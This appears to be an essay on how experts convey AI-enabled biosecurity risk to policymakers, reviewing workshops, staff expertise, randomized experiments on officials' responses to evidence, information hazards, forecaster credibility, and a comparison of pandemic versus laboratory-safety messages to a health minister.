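RAND and NTI held a workshop on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney et al., 2025) reports that the policymakers, technical experts and companies taking part all came from "advanced industrial economies". The participants wanted governments to stop debating broad scenarios and agree on measurable thresholds of model ability that would each trigger a specific safeguard.

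This advice is useful to officials because they can decide now what to do later without first agreeing on how likely an attack is. The summary came out seven months after the workshop, and by then an AI model had already matched the virologists.

The workshop also competed for attention with Vice President JD Vance, who warned at the same summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Administration officials later began to reconsider, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to a new frontier model. The column is about AI in general, not biosecurity specifically, and the columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. If he is right, officials learned more from what a model could do than from two years of expert warnings, though the warnings may have helped them understand what they saw.

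Experts have also discussed these risks at larger or longer meetings. In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, brought together experts from universities, companies and government to discuss accidents as well as misuse. The participants received three papers in advance, one of them by the institute's head of AI and national security, so they started partly from a campaigner's account of the problem. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting in April 2026 at Asilomar in California, where more than 100 experts discussed AI and nuclear and biological weapons. Experts need to debate with one another before they advise anyone else, but their meetings inform policymakers only if someone reports the results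 to them.

Tabletop exercises require more of officials, who have to make decisions as an imaginary crisis unfolds. In March 2021, before ChatGPT existed, NTI and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise about an engineered outbreak for 19 senior leaders and experts from several continents. They published the results that November. Among other things, NTI recommended a new international body to reduce the risks of biotechnology. Such a body, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, opened in 2024 and now works on DNA screening. NTI was already planning it before the exercise and later helped create it, so the exercise mainly helped win support for an existing idea.

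### Experts on the staff

Experts can also inform a government by working for it. Steph Guerra trained as a cancer biologist and joined the federal government about six months before the pandemic. She worked at the White House science office and then at the standards agency NIST, where she built up the government's capacity to test AI models for national security risks, as she told RAND (2026). An expert in her position doesn't have to persuade officials to meet, and can answer their follow-up questions.

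That kind of access depends on who is president. The White House used to have specialised staff who coordinated the many agencies that deal with biological hazards and gave senior officials scientific advice. Their number fell quickly after Trump returned to office. According to three former officials cited by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. Casagrande's briefing had the same weakness, because its audience was political appointees, who take much of what they learned with them when they leave.

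### Experts addressing their own governments

Most of these efforts addressed policymakers in Washington, London or Geneva. Sarawagi and Namdeo's article on India is one exception, and there are others in Asia.

On 20 February 2026, the month of India's AI summit, a panel discussed how the country should oversee AI tools for biological design. According to Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026), the speakers argued that Indian science is too varied for a single central authority and wanted to give more power to biosafety officers and information-security staff within institutions. This differs from INHR's advice to name one national agency, although a country could have a single contact for foreigners and still leave most of the checking to its laboratories. The Indian speakers knew better than a visiting expert might which arrangement their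 own institutions could manage.

Singapore's government invited scientists to a second international exchange on AI safety in May 2026, which produced the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The exchange covered AI safety research in general, so biology had to share attention with other topics. But because the government convened it, experts did not have to persuade officials to listen, which is the hardest part of informing policymakers. Trajano and colleagues, also in Singapore, have made more specific proposals on AI and biology to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

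African researchers have also written for African governments. In an August 2026 review, Masisi and colleagues tell regulators which existing forms and committees they could use, which is more practical than another warning about the risk. The review is too recent for a government to have done much about it.

Latin America is the largest gap in this outreach. None of INHR's endorsers is based there, and no campaign on AI and biology in the region comparable to the one in the United States has attracted much notice abroad. Experts may be doing less visible work in Spanish or Portuguese, or inside health ministries. Brazil, Chile and Mexico each nominated someone to the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel, so their governments each know at least one person who could brief a health minister on the subject.

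## Whether expert communication changes policymakers' priorities

Studying briefings and open letters can't show whether experts change policy, because nobody knows what the same officials would have done without them. Researchers can test this by choosing at random which officials receive some information and comparing them with the rest. The best of these experiments are about subjects such as taxes and school meals. They suggest that information can help officials do something they already want to do, but there is much less evidence that it changes what they want.

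### Brazilian mayors and a tax letter

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors at a training convention in Brasília in late 2016. The researchers randomly invited 881 mayors to a 45-minute session, and another 937 formed the comparison group. At the session, a local presenter explained that sending people tax reminder letters makes them more likely to pay, went through the research, and handed out a printed summary. Interviewers phoned the towns 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they used such letters, without knowing which group each town was in.

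About 32% of towns in the comparison group adopted the policy. A mayor's attendance at the session raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points, or about a third. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from just below zero to about 21 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the invitation raised adoption by about 4 points on average across all invited towns.

This study is the best evidence that telling politicians about research can change policy. However, the mayors already wanted more tax revenue, which is one reason the researchers chose the subject, and the session told them about a cheap way to get it. The session had no detectable effect on whether towns offered taxpayers financial incentives to pay, so it does not seem to have made tax collection in general a higher priority. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would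 have worked as well.

After a similar session, a health minister might require public laboratories to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, since such a rule is about as simple as a reminder letter. But unlike the letters, the rule would not bring in money. The presenter in Brasília could also cite trials of the letters' effects, whereas no trial can measure how many epidemics a screening rule prevents. The Brazilian result is an even weaker guide to laws on AI models, which are technically demanding and which powerful companies may oppose. Hjort and colleagues warn that officials may not act as readily on information about policies that are expensive, technical or politically sensitive.

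### How officials read uncertain evidence

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own towns. Those who then saw the result of a real study moved their estimates, on average, a little over a third of the way towards it, though about a quarter did not change theirs. Officials gave more weight to larger studies. Nakajima (2021) found that American state and local education officials also preferred larger studies, as well as studies from places like their own. Experts on engineered pandemics can offer neither large studies nor local ones, because there has been no AI-enabled epidemic to study anywhere.

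For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville recruited 400 people, mostly through the workshops and offices of two development banks. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants estimated the likelihood of various effects of cash payments and school meals, saw hypothetical results from two studies, and then estimated again. The officials knew less about the programmes than the researchers did, but they began with higher expectations and were more certain of them.

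Participants changed their minds more when the results were better than they expected than when they were worse. They also seemed to pay too little attention to how uncertain the results were, though this finding was weaker and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after seeing six typical studies, someone who responded this way would expect the programme to work about 9% better than the evidence warrants. That person would also be too confident, giving a range of likely effects 2.2 percentage points wide instead of 3.2.

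If officials treat news about risks the same way, evidence that DNA screening works should move them more than evidence that the danger is growing. This is a guess, because "good news" in the experiment meant that a programme had worked better than expected, and Hjort and colleagues found no such bias among Brazilian officials. It is also hard to predict how officials who neglect uncertainty would respond to a forecast of 0.3% a year from experts whose estimates differ 200-fold. They might remember 0.3% as an established fact or round it down to zero.

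In another part of the study, 308 participants divided real money between cash payments, school meals and further research. When the results for cash payments came with wide margins of error, participants gave 8.4 percentage points less to the payments and 5.7 points more to research. This seems sensible, but it is a problem for experts who are honest about how little they know about AI-biosecurity risk, because officials may respond by funding another study and delaying regulation.

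### Emails to legislators

At least one experiment has tested messages about AI on legislators. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT was released. Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others received expert information, and a comparison group received only a description of the think tank. Schiff and Schiff then counted who clicked on a link, or signed up for or attended a webinar.

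Expert information raised this kind of engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, so the two worked about equally well. Legislators also responded equally to emails about ethics and about economic competition. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that legislatures with more staff and resources responded much more, which is a problem for anyone hoping to reach poorly staffed parliaments by email. More encouragingly, legislators in states without an AI law were more likely to respond than those in states with one.

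Policymakers who click on a link may not change how they vote. The Williams story also described a real event, and there is not yet a known epidemic made with AI that experts could describe in the same way.

Studies on other subjects disagree about whether stories or numbers work better. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials, each with thousands of emails about substance use sent to American lawmakers who already championed the issue. In *Which information do politicians pay attention to?*, Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg emailed party candidates about four weeks before an election, offering a report on climate change or schools. Statistics and public opinion attracted the most interest, according to PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*. Experts on AI and biology can cite some statistics but little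 public opinion, since few voters seem to connect the two subjects.

Meeting legislators in person may work better than writing to them. The political scientist Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he had met about 75 legislators in a Southern U.S. state and given them randomly assigned briefings on bills. According to the center's summary, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues. If that holds elsewhere, an expert with little time should brief the one or two members whom the others already ask about science. But the bills were already on the legislature's agenda, and helping legislators decide how to vote is easier than persuading them to take up a subject nobody has raised.

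### Catastrophe and present harms

Some critics fear that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this, quotes a *Nature* editorial that called such talk "fearmongering". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the critics' concern in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

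The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

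Warnings about engineered pandemics are therefore unlikely to make the public worry less about job losses. The experiments are weaker evidence about ministers, because money a ministry spends on one risk can't be spent on the other, whereas people can worry about both. Participants also read only a few headlines once, while ministers may be lobbied for years.

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but they still thought immediate harms more likely, which is an uncomfortable result for advocates of early action. A minister could likewise become more concerned about a pandemic without changing the budget. Agreeing is also easy when it requires no sacrifice. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear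 war, but they were not asked to give anything up for it.

Some campaigners have concluded that their messages should start with more immediate problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with issues such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to recent AI incidents, and ending with catastrophe. This message appealed to both liberals and conservatives in the firm's focus groups. The evidence is fairly weak, since Trippenbach works for the campaign organisation Seismic, and focus groups are too small to show how most voters, let alone ministers, would react.

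### Evidence an official cannot see

Experts on AI-biosecurity risk often can't show officials all their evidence, because the details that would convince an official might also help an attacker. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of risk, which comes from spreading true information, an information hazard. If testers find that a model gave useful help with a dangerous task, they can publish that conclusion but not the model's answers, so officials have to trust a summary that outside scientists can't check.

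Experts also disagree about what they can safely publish. In December 2011, an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave details out of two papers on bird flu. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and the journals published both papers that year.

The usual response is to brief officials in secret, so that they can see the details and question the people who ran the tests. This works best in governments such as those of the United States and Britain, which have security-cleared staff and scientific advisers. A health ministry in a small country may have neither. Secret evidence can also be wrong. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell cited intelligence when he told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological agents. Investigators found none after the invasion. Officials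 who accept a secret briefing should therefore bring a scientist they have chosen themselves.

Much of the most useful evidence is safe to share. An official can learn that 36 of 38 DNA suppliers shipped a dangerous order without learning how the testers placed it. Researchers can also use harmless substitutes, as in the laboratory trial, and publish the results in full. They can discuss weak defences more openly than what an attacker could do, which is a good reason to base the case for a rule on those weaknesses.

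### What quiet years prove

Experts lose credibility when they warn of a disaster that doesn't happen. In 1976, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped after reports linked the vaccine to a rare form of paralysis. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of any. Officials who remember either episode have some reason to discount the next warning.

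Experts can protect their credibility by stating a probability. An expert who says only that a disaster "could happen next year" will look wrong if the year passes without one, even if the risk was real. If the risk of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 3%, so a forecaster should expect a decade without one. A forecaster who puts the risk at 1.5% a year should expect the same, with a probability of 86%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore do little to show which estimate was right.

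This defence is a little too convenient, because officials can't check a forecast that a decade without a disaster hardly tests. Forecasters can earn trust by also predicting results that will soon be known, such as those of model tests and laboratory trials. Their record on these is mixed. They underestimated how soon AI would match virologists but were too quick to expect novices to succeed in the laboratory, so it is hard to accuse them of always exaggerating.

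### Sellers who warn

Some of the loudest warnings come from companies that sell the technology. One reason, according to a commentary in The Wire Science, is that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs these companies far less than dealing with the harm they already do. Hoes and Gilardi report a similar criticism, that stories of catastrophe serve the interests of technology companies.

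AI companies' warnings may be true even if the companies have a motive to exaggerate, and the companies usually see the test results first. An official can ask what a company would lose if governments acted on its warning. A request for a regulator with the power to block the company's own next model would be much better evidence that it believes its warning than a request for rules on DNA sellers.

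Independent testing is a better answer because it makes the company's motives less important. But testers are only partly independent if they rely on developers' permission or industry funding. A legal right of access and more public funding would reduce this dependence. Countries that can't afford their own tests can use tests run by others. They should give more weight to testers who sometimes report that a model made no difference, because an alarming result is hard to believe from a tester who has never published a reassuring one.

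### Two messages to a health minister

Suppose an expert has ten minutes with a health minister who has little money, and must choose between two messages.

The pandemic message is that AI is making it easier to engineer a disease that could kill millions. Forecasters put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic at around 0.3% a year and fear it will rise, so the minister should make the danger a priority.

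The laboratory message is about the country's own laboratories, some of which handle dangerous samples without a trained safety officer. In 2004, SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, leading to nine cases and one death. The expert suggests requiring every such laboratory to have a safety officer and requiring public laboratories to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The safety officers would help prevent accidents now, and both rules would make deliberate misuse harder as AI improves. The expert leaves a one-page draft.

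The evidence gives little reason to think the minister would listen more closely to one message than the other. Although the laboratory message contains a true story, stories and facts worked about equally well with American legislators.

A health minister is more likely to act on the laboratory message. The Brazilian mayors proved willing to adopt a cheap, simple measure that served a goal they already had, and the laboratory rules are roughly that kind of measure. Health ministers already know that an outbreak from one of their own laboratories would be a disaster. But even if the whole effect of the tax session carried over, only about ten more of every hundred ministers who heard the message would adopt the rules. The true number is probably lower, because these rules don't bring in revenue and they require paying safety officers.

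If the minister reacts to the pandemic message as the public reacted to headlines, she will worry somewhat more about catastrophe and as much as before about malaria. None of these experiments suggests that she would then shift any funding, and the message doesn't propose any specific action.

This comparison is slightly unfair, because the expert could attach the same two rules to the pandemic message. Whether fear of an engineered pandemic would make a minister more likely to sign them is conjecture. The pandemic message might persuade a minister who also sits on a national security council, but put off one who has heard too many foreign experts predict disaster.

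Whether the laboratory message would do much about AI-biosecurity risk in the long run is also conjecture. The two rules don't cover private buyers or AI models, and a minister who has signed them may feel she has dealt with the subject, but her new safety officers might warn her about AI themselves. Either way, the expert should mention AI openly, since a minister who later discovered an unstated purpose would have good reason not to invite the expert back.

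Researchers could compare the two messages directly in a trial, but they would probably have to test them on universities, hospitals or provincial governments, many of which run laboratories and buy DNA themselves. If 10% of national ministries would adopt the rules after one message and 20% after the other, a trial would need about 400 ministries to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and there are only about 200 countries.
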